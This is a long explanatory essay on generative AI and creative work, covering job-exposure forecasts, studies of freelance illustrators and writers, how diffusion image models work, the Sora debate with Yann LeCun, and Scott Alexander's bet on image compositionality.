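Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalled in *DALL•E 2*, a blog post about the company's new text-to-image model, that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and perhaps someday creative work. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he wrote. He published the post on the day of the model's research launch, which Kahn (2022) reported in *Move over, Photoshop* on 6 April 2022.

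Altman had held the conventional view himself. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) compares two of his appearances at the same conference. In 2014 he said that no computer system was anywhere near being any good in cases requiring judgement, creativity or empathy. In October 2023 he said that creativity had been "easier for AI than people thought". Altman was selling the product he cited as evidence, so he had a reason to emphasise its abilities. People with less at stake in image generators were also changing their estimates.

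In 2017 and again in 2023, the consultancy McKinsey estimated when machines would match the median human at various abilities. Its median date for creativity moved from about 2048 to about 2023, which meant it thought machines had roughly reached that level already. Its date for understanding natural language moved even further, from about 2055 to about 2025, while its date for sensory perception did not change.

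The chart covers business-related tasks and uses the median human as its standard, and most people have limited artistic skill. A program that can write a passable advertising slogan might meet this standard for creativity without being able to write a good novel. The method also doesn't deserve much trust, because its estimate moved by 25 years within six years. That change is good evidence that the earlier estimate was poor, but it gives less support to the new one.

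Several studies in 2023 estimated how exposed each occupation was to the new models. Exposure is the share of the work that a technology could do or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it that way. According to an article in the NZ Herald, the question behind these studies was roughly how much work the technology could take over if cost did not matter and the only aim was to automate as much labour as possible. Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that the models could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania also published an estimate.

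McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* found that generative AI raised the automation potential of creative and arts-management jobs by 25 percentage points, compared with 4 points each for builders and agriculture. It attributes most of the overall rise to machines' better understanding of language, which it says is necessary for activities that take up a quarter of all working time. These figures support Altman's remark about the order, but only for recent progress. They measure how much each occupation's exposure rose, and factory work had been automated long before image generators existed.

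Frey and Osborne have criticised judging a job by the fraction of its tasks that machines can do. They point out that lamplighters disappeared even though nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Judged by its tasks, the job would have looked safe. The same mistake could make an illustrator look safe because no program can meet a client in person to discuss a commission, when a client with an image generator may not need that meeting.

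### What happened to freelance illustrators and writers

Economists first looked for employment effects in online markets such as Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for small jobs. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) explains that these markets should react early because the work is short-term and on demand, so clients can change their minds quickly. Because the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was sudden and few people expected its success, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment.

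Hui and colleagues (2024) used Upwork employment histories to compare freelancers in the occupations that the new tools could affect most with freelancers in less affected ones, before and after each tool's release. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Suppose illustrators went from 2.0 jobs a month to 1.7 while the comparison group went from 2.0 to 1.9. Illustrators lost 0.3, but 0.1 of that probably reflects a slow market, since the comparison group lost the same amount. The researcher attributes the other 0.2 to the image generators, which is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without them.

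After ChatGPT's release, freelancers offering writing services had 2% fewer jobs per month and earned 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports declines of 4.7% and 5.1% for what appears to be the same study, but counts only freelancers who received some work. Hui and colleagues found similar losses among freelancers in design and image services after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were released.

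*From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI fared no better than their lower-rated peers, and gives some evidence that they fared worse. Perhaps clients who used to pay extra for quality found that a cheaper freelancer with the new tools was good enough, or that they could do the work themselves.

Demirci and colleagues (2025) counted the jobs that clients posted and found much larger effects. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises their results as a 21% fall in postings for automatable writing and coding jobs, compared with more manual ones, and a 17% fall for image creation. The losses per freelancer may have been small because some freelancers left. If 500 people share 1,000 jobs, they have two each. If postings fall by 17% to 830 and 80 people leave, the remaining 420 still have almost two each. An average over the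 people who stayed would then miss most of the fall in work. The studies also used different comparison groups, which may explain some of the gap.

The evidence on pictures is less consistent than the evidence on text. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* describes another Upwork study, from 2023, which found falling demand for text and coding work but not for image work. The suggested explanation is that the image tools of the time were too narrow. Timing could also matter, because DALL-E 2 came out months before ChatGPT, and a researcher who took ChatGPT's release as the starting point would count any earlier loss of illustration work as part of the baseline.

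*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* also summarises work by Teutloff and colleagues (2025), who found that demand fell most for short jobs in work the models could do themselves, such as writing and translation. In work the models assisted, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) offers more recent evidence, from interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI in their work, and seven said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human freelancers. Among the nine in marketing and writing, six used it and four said it was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old who does graphic design and video editing, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in at most 15 minutes. Thirty interviews cannot measure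 how much work has disappeared, but they show that the people who fear the tools are largely the same people who use them.

### Exposure, falling demand and replacement

McKinsey estimated exposure, and an illustrator is exposed if a program could make some of her pictures. The platform studies measured demand, which falls if clients commission fewer pictures or pay less for them. Frey and Osborne forecast the replacement of whole occupations, which for illustrators would mean that clients no longer need any. People can therefore cite all three and argue about different things.

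A 17% fall in postings is a serious loss for people who live on commissions, but most postings remained. The platform studies also cover a part of the market where work is unusually easy to cancel, so staff designers at publishers and novelists with a following may have fared quite differently.

What companies tell the press is a poor guide to how many jobs AI has replaced. Altman said in March 2026 that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, whether or not AI was the reason, but that the threat to jobs was real (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in June 2024 that some creative jobs might disappear, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place" (Fortune, 2024). Neither remark included an estimate of how many jobs had been lost.

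The platform studies do not properly test Altman's claim about the order either. The sites offer computer work, not plumbing or lorry driving, so the studies only compare some kinds of computer work with others. Driving allows a rougher comparison. The 2013 ranking gave taxi drivers a 0.89 probability of automation and drivers of heavy trucks 0.79. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne wrote that companies had so far used autonomous vehicles mainly in structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. By then freelance writers had already lost work to ChatGPT, so in this case at least, the effect on creative workers came first.

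### Frey and Osborne's defence

*Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne's reappraisal of their forecast, appeared in a journal in February 2024. In it, they asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon automate. They recalled their two requirements for a machine to make a subtle joke and wrote that "we now have both", since language models had learned from a vast amount of human writing and developers had trained them further on people's judgements of their answers. They still thought that AI was unlikely to replace human creativity completely in the foreseeable future.

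Illustrators can lose a good deal of work before 2033, the outer end of the 2013 forecast's "a decade or two", without the forecast being wrong. It counted an occupation as automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks. According to the paper, its probabilities did not cover technology that takes over some tasks and frees people for others.

Anyone who defends the forecast this way has to apply the same standard to the jobs it called high-risk. Many readers took the 47% as a warning of mass unemployment, and Verso Books' *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* points out that this had not happened by 2020. Frey and Osborne can answer that they never said how many jobs would disappear, or when. That is fair, but it leaves very little in the ranking that anyone could have proved wrong.

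Their more interesting defence is that originality remains a bottleneck to automation. Generative models, they argue, recombine existing work. Mixing Mozart with Schubert will not produce Arvo Pärt, and no collection of impressionist paintings would have led Marcel Duchamp to exhibit a porcelain urinal as *Fountain*. They ask what prompt Duchamp could have given a machine to produce that idea. AI does best when people can specify what to optimise, such as the score in a video game, and nobody can specify this in advance for something entirely new. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

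As evidence, they cite a 2023 crowdsourcing experiment that compared people with AI, in which the AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than the human ones. They also discuss a user who asked ChatGPT to explain, in the style of the King James Bible, how to remove a peanut-butter sandwich from a video recorder. The prose was excellent, but the advice was to stick a knife between the sandwich and the machine, which they thought even a toddler would know was not going to work very well.

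Examples like the sandwich show what ChatGPT could do in late 2022. Frey and Osborne also suggested that language models might already be near their limit, because training data and computing budgets could not grow much more. Developers have made far better models since then, so this part of the case has weakened. The argument about Duchamp does not depend on how good the models of 2023 were. It resembles Boden's distinction between exploring a style and transforming it, and is vague in the same way.

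The larger problem is that the argument about Duchamp has little to do with the occupations in the 2013 ranking. O\*NET defines originality as the ability to come up with "unusual or clever ideas about a given topic", or creative ways to solve a problem, which is an ability ordinary working designers have. Most illustrators and copywriters earn their living from variations on familiar things. If machines can do that work but not what Duchamp did, originality may protect a few exceptional artists, whereas the forecast was about everyone in the field.

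Altman wrote in his 2022 post that good ideas would replace specific skills as the limit on what people can do. Someone with Duchamp's idea for a picture could use a machine to carry it out, even if the machine had no originality, and might then do without the assistants and illustrators who used to help. The human contribution would remain essential, but fewer people might be paid for it.

Frey and Osborne's expectations about pay changed more than their expectations about replacement. In their 2013 model, cheaper computers could only make creative labour more valuable. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey works, summarises their later reappraisal as finding that creative jobs are less prone to automation, but that creative professionals may face more competition and lower wages because AI makes content easier to create.

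## How image generators improved between 2021 and 2022

Altman was introducing DALL-E 2 when he wrote that automation seemed to be arriving in the opposite order. Pictures were the first machine-made art to change many people's minds about what machines can do. Less than five months after his post, anyone with a gaming computer could download a program that turned a sentence into a detailed picture. Researchers had been publishing better image generators for years, but the change looked sudden to most people.

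### From laboratory models to public tools

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained in competition, one to make pictures and the other to tell them from real photographs. Researchers soon trained GANs and other models on captioned photographs to generate pictures from captions. In 2015 Elman Mansimov and colleagues published a model whose pictures were 32 pixels on a side, about the size of a desktop icon. GANs could also be unstable in training, and some made only a few kinds of picture.

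In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E and CLIP together. The first DALL-E worked much like a large language model, except that when given a caption it predicted coded patches of a picture one by one. CLIP, which doesn't make pictures, has one network for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its own caption would get similar lists. As *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022) explains, CLIP can then measure how well any picture fits any text.

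OpenAI released CLIP but not the full DALL-E, and other people quickly connected CLIP to their own generators. In a typical setup, the program made a picture, CLIP scored how well it matched the prompt, and the program repeatedly adjusted the picture to raise the score. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, lists several such methods.

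OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and at first let only a small group use it. In July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list, and at the end of September it opened the service to everyone. Google researchers described their model, Imagen, in May in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022). They released neither the code nor a public demonstration, explaining that an audit had found pornography and racist slurs in one of their sources of training data, and that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin.

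The small company Midjourney opened its image generator, also called Midjourney, to the public in July through the chat service Discord. Within two months, a picture made with it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In August the start-up Stability AI, working with academic researchers, released Stable Diffusion, which people could download, modify and run on their own computers.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

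DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models. Their developers taught a network to remove noise by adding random noise to real pictures and training the network to identify what they had added.

A computer can store the brightness of a pixel as a number from −1 (black) to 1 (white). *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) gives the formula for adding noise, which in simpler symbols is

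x_t = √a_t × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × e

Here x_0 is the original pixel, x_t is the same pixel at noise level t, and e is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share of the original picture's variance that is left is a_t, which falls from near 1 towards 0 as t rises. The formula uses square roots because halving every value in a picture leaves a quarter of its variance.

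For a light pixel with x_0 = 0.8, the formula gives these results.

| Share of signal left, a_t | Mean of the noisy pixel | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

At a_t = 0.25, a random draw of e = 1 changes the pixel from 0.8 to 0.4 + 0.87 = 1.27, and a draw of e = −1 changes it to 0.4 − 0.87 = −0.47. Nobody could recover the original 0.8 from either result alone.

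The network can do better because it uses the whole picture. If the pixel is in a patch of pale sky, its neighbours started with nearly the same brightness but received different noise, so averaging them cancels much of the noise and reveals how bright the patch was. With more training, the network learns subtler patterns, such as where the second eye goes in a face.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained their network to predict e. In each round of training, the program picks a picture and a noise level at random, adds the noise and asks the network for an estimate of e. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Anyone who has an estimate of the noise also has an estimate of the clean picture, because the formula can be turned round:

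estimated x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) × estimated e) / √a_t

Suppose the noisy pixel is 1.27, the true noise was 1, and the network estimates 0.9. The formula gives a clean pixel of about 0.97 instead of 0.8, an error of 0.17. At a_t = 0.01, the same 0.1 mistake in the noise would produce an error of about 1, half the range from black to white. A standard diffusion model therefore takes many steps to get from pure noise to a finished picture. Its first estimates are little more than blurs, and they are used only to set the direction of the next step.

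*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) sets out how Ho and his colleagues' method generates a picture. In outline, the program works like this:

1. It fills a grid with random numbers.
2. The network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program calculates the clean picture that this estimate implies.
3. The program combines that picture with the current grid to make a slightly less noisy grid, and adds a little fresh noise.
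4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the lowest noise level, leaving out the fresh noise the last time.

To make the program draw what a prompt describes, developers add a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and train the image network to use these numbers when it estimates the noise. Saharia and colleagues used T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, as the encoder. They found that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image network.

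DALL-E 2 uses CLIP instead. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that one part of DALL-E 2 turns the caption into the list of numbers that CLIP might give a suitable picture, and another part makes a picture to match that list.

A model trained this way may still follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a simple remedy. During training, the program sometimes hides the caption (10% of the time for Imagen), so the same network learns to estimate noise with a prompt and without one. When it makes a picture, it does both and exaggerates the difference:

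guided estimate = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

If the network estimates 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a weight of w = 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary estimate. A weight of 3 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1, which moves the picture much further toward the prompt.

One drawback of stronger guidance, according to *Generative Models* (2026), is that it makes the pictures for a given prompt more alike. It can also produce garish colours, because the exaggerated estimates push pixel values beyond the range from −1 to 1. Saharia and colleagues scaled the values back into range at every step. If the extreme values reach 1.5, the program divides every value by 1.5, which preserves detail that cutting off the extremes would destroy.

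Running all these steps on a large picture takes a lot of computation. Imagen first makes a picture 64 pixels on a side, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end. For a picture 512 pixels on a side, the compressed version has 1/48 as many numbers, which helps explain why Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer.

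### Was the jump sudden?

Researchers usually measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass a large set of generated pictures and a large set of real ones through an image-recognition network, which describes each picture with about two thousand numbers. FID compares the averages and the spread of these numbers in the two sets. With only one number per picture, the formula would be

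FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s₁ and s₂ the two standard deviations. Lower is better, and zero would be a perfect match. Researchers introduced FID in 2017, so the scores published at the time do not go back to the first GANs.

Saharia and colleagues collected published scores on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with captions. Some models had trained on COCO's photographs, which gave them an advantage.

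| Published | Model | FID if trained on COCO | FID if not | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AttnGAN | 35.49 | – | no public service |
| 2019 | DM-GAN | 32.64 | – | no public service |
| January 2021 | XMC-GAN | 9.33 | – | no public service |
| early 2021 | DALL-E | – | 17.89 | none |
| November 2021 | LAFITE | 8.12 | 26.94 | no public service |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | – | 12.24 | reduced version only |
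| March 2022 | Make-A-Scene | 7.55 | – | none |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | – | 10.39 | everyone from September 2022 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | – | 7.27 | none at publication |

By this measure XMC-GAN, a Google model little known outside the field, was better than DALL-E 2, which came out fifteen months later. But XMC-GAN was trained on the same kind of photographs as those in the test, and LAFITE's two scores suggest how much such training can improve a result. DALL-E 2 was not trained on COCO, and its users could ask for unusual scenes, such as an astronaut on a horse, as easily as ordinary ones, such as a kitchen.

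General-purpose models caught up with the specialists in the sixteen months after DALL-E, and their FID scores did not jump when the public got access. FID is a limited measure, however, because it compares whole sets of pictures. A model could score well even if every picture illustrated the wrong caption.

Saharia and colleagues also showed raters a real photograph and a picture that Imagen had made from the same caption, and asked which looked more real. Raters chose Imagen's picture about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to about 44% when the researchers left out captions that mentioned people. Raters also judged how accurately the caption described each picture, and Imagen's pictures scored 91.4 out of 100, compared with 91.9 for the real photographs.

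Imagen's makers thought COCO captions, which describe ordinary scenes, were too easy to show the differences between good models. They put together 200 harder prompts, some taken from other researchers and from Reddit, and raters clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on these. If Google's own test is right, Imagen was the better model in mid-2022, but the public couldn't use it.

Steady improvement can make an image generator suddenly more useful. Suppose an illustrator needs a picture to get five things right, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 60% each, only 8% of the pictures are usable. At 80% each, 33% are usable, and at 95%, 77% are. Between the first case and the last, the model's accuracy on each thing rises by just over half, but the illustrator goes from discarding nearly every picture to keeping most of them. Real pictures don't divide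 into five independent parts, but people who need a complete picture will generally notice a sharper change than an average score over many small features would show.

The timing of public access explains only part of the reaction to image generators. In 2021 people could already make pictures for free with CLIP and other released models. The results were often striking and dreamlike, but the hobby stayed fairly small. Imagen produced high-quality images, but the public couldn't use it. The public reaction came in mid-2022, when good models became openly available and people who had last looked at machine-made pictures a few years earlier saw all the progress at once.

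### Why pictures came early

Image generators had an unusual supply of training material because people had been putting captioned images on the web for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on about 650 million captioned images, and Google trained Imagen on about 860 million. There is no comparable archive of robot hands folding laundry, with a description of each movement. The supply of training data, which was not among Frey and Osborne's nine numbers, explains why machines learned to illustrate before they learned to do housework. It does not explain why good pictures came before good novels, since the web holds even more text than pictures.

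Small errors also matter less in pictures than in computer programs or novels. A picture 1,024 pixels on a side has about a million pixels, and viewers may not notice if thousands of them are slightly the wrong shade. One wrong character can stop a program from running, and a mistake about who has died can ruin a novel's plot. The early generators' failures fit this explanation fairly well. They did much better with clouds and foliage than with hands, faces and lettering, where people notice small mistakes. Imagen's lower score for pictures of people also fits.

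The speed at which a viewer can judge pictures matters just as much. An image generator can leave evaluation, which Boden had expected to be the hard part of machine creativity, to a user who needs about a second per picture. If only one picture in five is good, a batch of eight contains at least one good picture 83% of the time. Choosing the best of eight novels would take weeks. Cope selected from EMI's output in the same way, which made it hard to say how much of the music was his.

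Image generation works best for people who are not looking for anything in particular. *Sora What*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author was usually disappointed when he wanted a specific image but often got great results when he wanted anything with a certain mood. Researchers and critics soon focused on specific requests, and DALL-E 2's trouble with them led to a bet over five prompts.

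### Yann LeCun and Sora

Video lacks some of these advantages. A minute of film at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, and a person's face has to look the same from one frame to the next. Viewers might overlook an odd shadow in a still picture, but they notice when it jumps. Several companies, including Google and Meta, showed text-to-video models in 2022, but the clips were short and rough.

Yann LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In February 2024 he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that AI was cognitively less sophisticated than cats and dogs (Gulf Today, *AI will not replace humans any time soon Chief AI Scientist*, 2024). According to *Sora What*, he also said that month that nobody knew how to make the kind of video OpenAI was about to show.

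On 15 February, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that could turn a prompt into a video up to one minute long, as *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* reported. Sora is a diffusion model that divides a video into small blocks of space and time and removes the noise from all of them together, which helps keep the frames consistent. OpenAI described it as a step towards simulating the physical world.

LeCun replied that making realistic videos "does not indicate that a system understands the physical world", according to the blog of VIVE, a maker of virtual-reality headsets. He wrote that generating is very different from predicting what causes what. A generator can show any glass falling off any table in any of countless ways, but a robot about to push a particular glass has to predict what that glass will do.

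Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI researcher, did not object to generating pixels to make videos, but he called it "a losing proposition" as a way of learning how the world works, as Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* reported. He also expected generative models of sensory input to fail, according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. His alternative was V-JEPA, a Meta model that fills in the missing parts of a video as an abstract summary and ignores details such as the exact position of every leaf.

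If LeCun meant that nobody could make convincing video, Sora proved him wrong within days. He may have meant something narrower, since his employer had shown a video generator in 2022 and he would have known about it. It is hard to tell because *Sora What* only paraphrases the remark. His reply is about understanding, and a good video cannot refute it, just as a good mazurka could not prove that EMI felt anything.

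Sora's early mistakes gave him some support. *No, Sora Has Not "Learned Physics"*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, lists levitating chairs, exploding basketballs and people who suddenly change size. Marcus concluded that Sora was at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, and not a reliable guide to how it works. *Sora What* argues in Sora's defence that people also get by on rough "folk physics" most of the time, though that is enough for most people to know that chairs don't float.

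*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) later tested the question more systematically by giving models the beginning of a real video and having them continue it for five seconds. The scenes involved solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. The models were better at predicting where something would happen than when or how much. Motamed considered none of the five categories solved.

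*YoCausal* tests diffusion models by playing real videos backwards and measuring how well the models remove noise from them. A model that has learned which way time runs should do worse on the reversed version, just as a person would find it odd to see smoke going back into a chimney. Tests of 13 models showed that a sense of time's direction did not bring an understanding of cause and effect, and the models remained well below people at understanding cause and effect.

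These results favour LeCun's reply over his earlier remark. They don't establish his stronger claim, that generating pixels can never lead to understanding, because a low score today is weak evidence of what a larger model would do. V-JEPA does show that his alternative can learn something. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) reports that the model registers "surprise", a large error in its predictions, when it sees physically impossible events. Infants react similarly when an object seems to pass through another. LeCun has since left Meta to chair the start-up AMI Labs. In 2026 he was still arguing for what he calls world models, systems that predict the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, as Brown University (2026) reported from a lecture there.

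### Image and video models in 2026

OpenAI released Sora to paying customers in December 2024, ten months after showing it, and released a second version in September 2025. In the spring of 2026 it announced it was shutting Sora down. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported in November that OpenAI might revive it.

Image generators have become everyday tools. ChatGPT Images 2, which OpenAI released in April 2026, can lay out whole magazine pages and handle non-Latin scripts, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Previews ChatGPT Images 2 Generation Model with Real-World Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 on 4 November. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) cites company figures that Images 2.6 can make a simple picture in six seconds and that people create 4 billion images a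 week with OpenAI's tools.

Some of these programs also do part of the evaluating that early users had to do themselves. Meta says its Muse Image model can search the web for facts, write code to get details right, and revise a picture that hasn't worked out (Mint, *Meta's latest AI model can generate images, websites and even QR codes*). Users may still have trouble keeping a character or product the same across a series of edits. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) calls this a practical challenge for image tools generally, though OpenAI says its new model has improved at it.

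Leading video models now also produce sound, and a typical clip lasts 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). That is shorter than Sora's longest demonstrations of 2024. One reader of *Sora What* predicted at the time that within two years a team of five to ten people would make the equivalent of a $500 million Marvel film for less than $1 million. A two-hour film would take at least 240 clips of 30 seconds, and the lead actor would have to look the same in each.

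Video makers still complain that models struggle to keep a face the same. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 test of four Chinese models, describes a hero who becomes a different person in the next shot, shop signs covered in garbled characters, and noodles that twist unconvincingly when lifted with chopsticks. Fight scenes tend to look weak because the blows lack force. Failed attempts also cost money, and the testers had spent a hundred yuan after only a few videos.

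Some people avoid the problem by asking a general-purpose model such as Claude Opus 5.5 for a video. The model writes a program that draws the animation and assembles the sound, rather than generating the frames itself. DoNews mentions a promotional film that someone made this way for two dollars. The pictures are less realistic, but the model can change a shot by editing a few lines of code, without changing the rest of the film.

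## The bet on whether image generators could follow a detailed description

Early image generators were much better at conveying a mood than at following instructions. When a user asked DALL-E 2 for an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick, it often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers use the word compositionality for correctly depicting how the parts of a description relate, as well as the parts themselves. In June 2022 two people bet $100 on whether image generators would manage this within three years. Unlike Hofstadter's predictions about music, the bet had written terms, a deadline and a judge.

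### Why Alexander and Vitor disagreed

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. He asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The results ranged from a library with a stained-glass window to "a half-human, half-raven abomination". He wrote that a slightly better language model would probably solve most of these problems, and he expected them to go away with a few months of research. The guess was reasonable because Google had just found benefits from using a larger text encoder.

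A reader called Vitor thought this was naive. He argued that DALL-E failed because it had no internal model of the world. He thought language models had the same fault, since they did well only on vague requests, such as for poetry. Truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence, and he offered to bet on it.

Alexander explained why he accepted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. In January 2020, Gary Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that the language model GPT-2 got wrong. For example, when told that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine of these prompts on a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had got wrong, and gave the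 later version four and a half out of six. He predicted that the same thing would happen with pictures. He expected that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all of these problems.

He acknowledged that Marcus could be wrong about every example and still be right that the models lacked something important. Someone could fix a particular silly mistake in ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, without giving it anything like human intelligence.

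### The terms and the scores

Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts, each of which named a style and a scene.

| Style | Scene |
|---|---|
| Stained glass | a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth |
| Oil painting | a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat |
| Digital art | a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail |
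| 3D render | an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick |
| Pixel art | a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball |

On 1 June 2025 they would give the five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten pictures for each. A prompt would pass if at least one of its pictures was correct in every detail, and Alexander would win if three of the five passed. If the two disagreed about the result, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

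DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts at the time of the bet. Its closest attempt showed a farmer with a basketball standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that he had already won. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts on Imagen. Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots because Imagen would not draw people. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. He gave another Google model, Parti, two out of five and gave Stable Diffusion none. He noted that Google had announced Imagen in May, so the model he thought had won the bet was probably older than the bet.

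Many readers thought Alexander was marking too generously. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and evaluate models, asked ten of his evaluators to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on whether one llama had a bell on its tail or just a globe near its rear. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. That left one clear pass, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

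Surge AI also had 20 evaluators compare pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 without telling them which model had made each one. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, including the farmer prompt, which Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2. Some evaluators pointed out that the cat prompt is ambiguous, because the man could be the one in the top hat.

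The next full test came in January 2024. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that DALL-E 3 passed two prompts and that all 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL-E 3 came close to a third pass with two pictures of the astronaut and the fox. Chen asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. They said one fox was floating near the astronaut, so he was not holding it. In the other picture, what might have been lipstick looked to them like a tongue or a cherry.

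Google's Imagen 3 probably did well enough to win the bet in December 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, gave it four out of five, based on only about four pictures per prompt. Alexander scored what seems to have been the same test and gave it three, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and decided to wait for the deadline.

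On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, OpenAI's model for both text and images. All five images were right on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint and people judge colours relative to the surrounding light.

| Tested | Model | Prompts passed | Who scored it |
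|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Chen |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

Vitor conceded, but he complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly to suit the models and had then claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

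Alexander won the bet, but his more specific forecasts were less accurate. The problem took about three years to solve rather than a few months, and DALL-E 3 did not solve it. GPT-4o also may not have been just a bigger version of earlier models. Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten believed that it made pictures much as a language model writes text, which would be a change in design.

### What forecasters expected for 2023

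Alexander's prediction contest for 2023 included a question on whether any model would win the bet by the end of that year, with Chen as the judge. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people answered it. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90%. Alexander reports 62% for users of prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a probability. The two figures may come from different dates as well as different groups of people.

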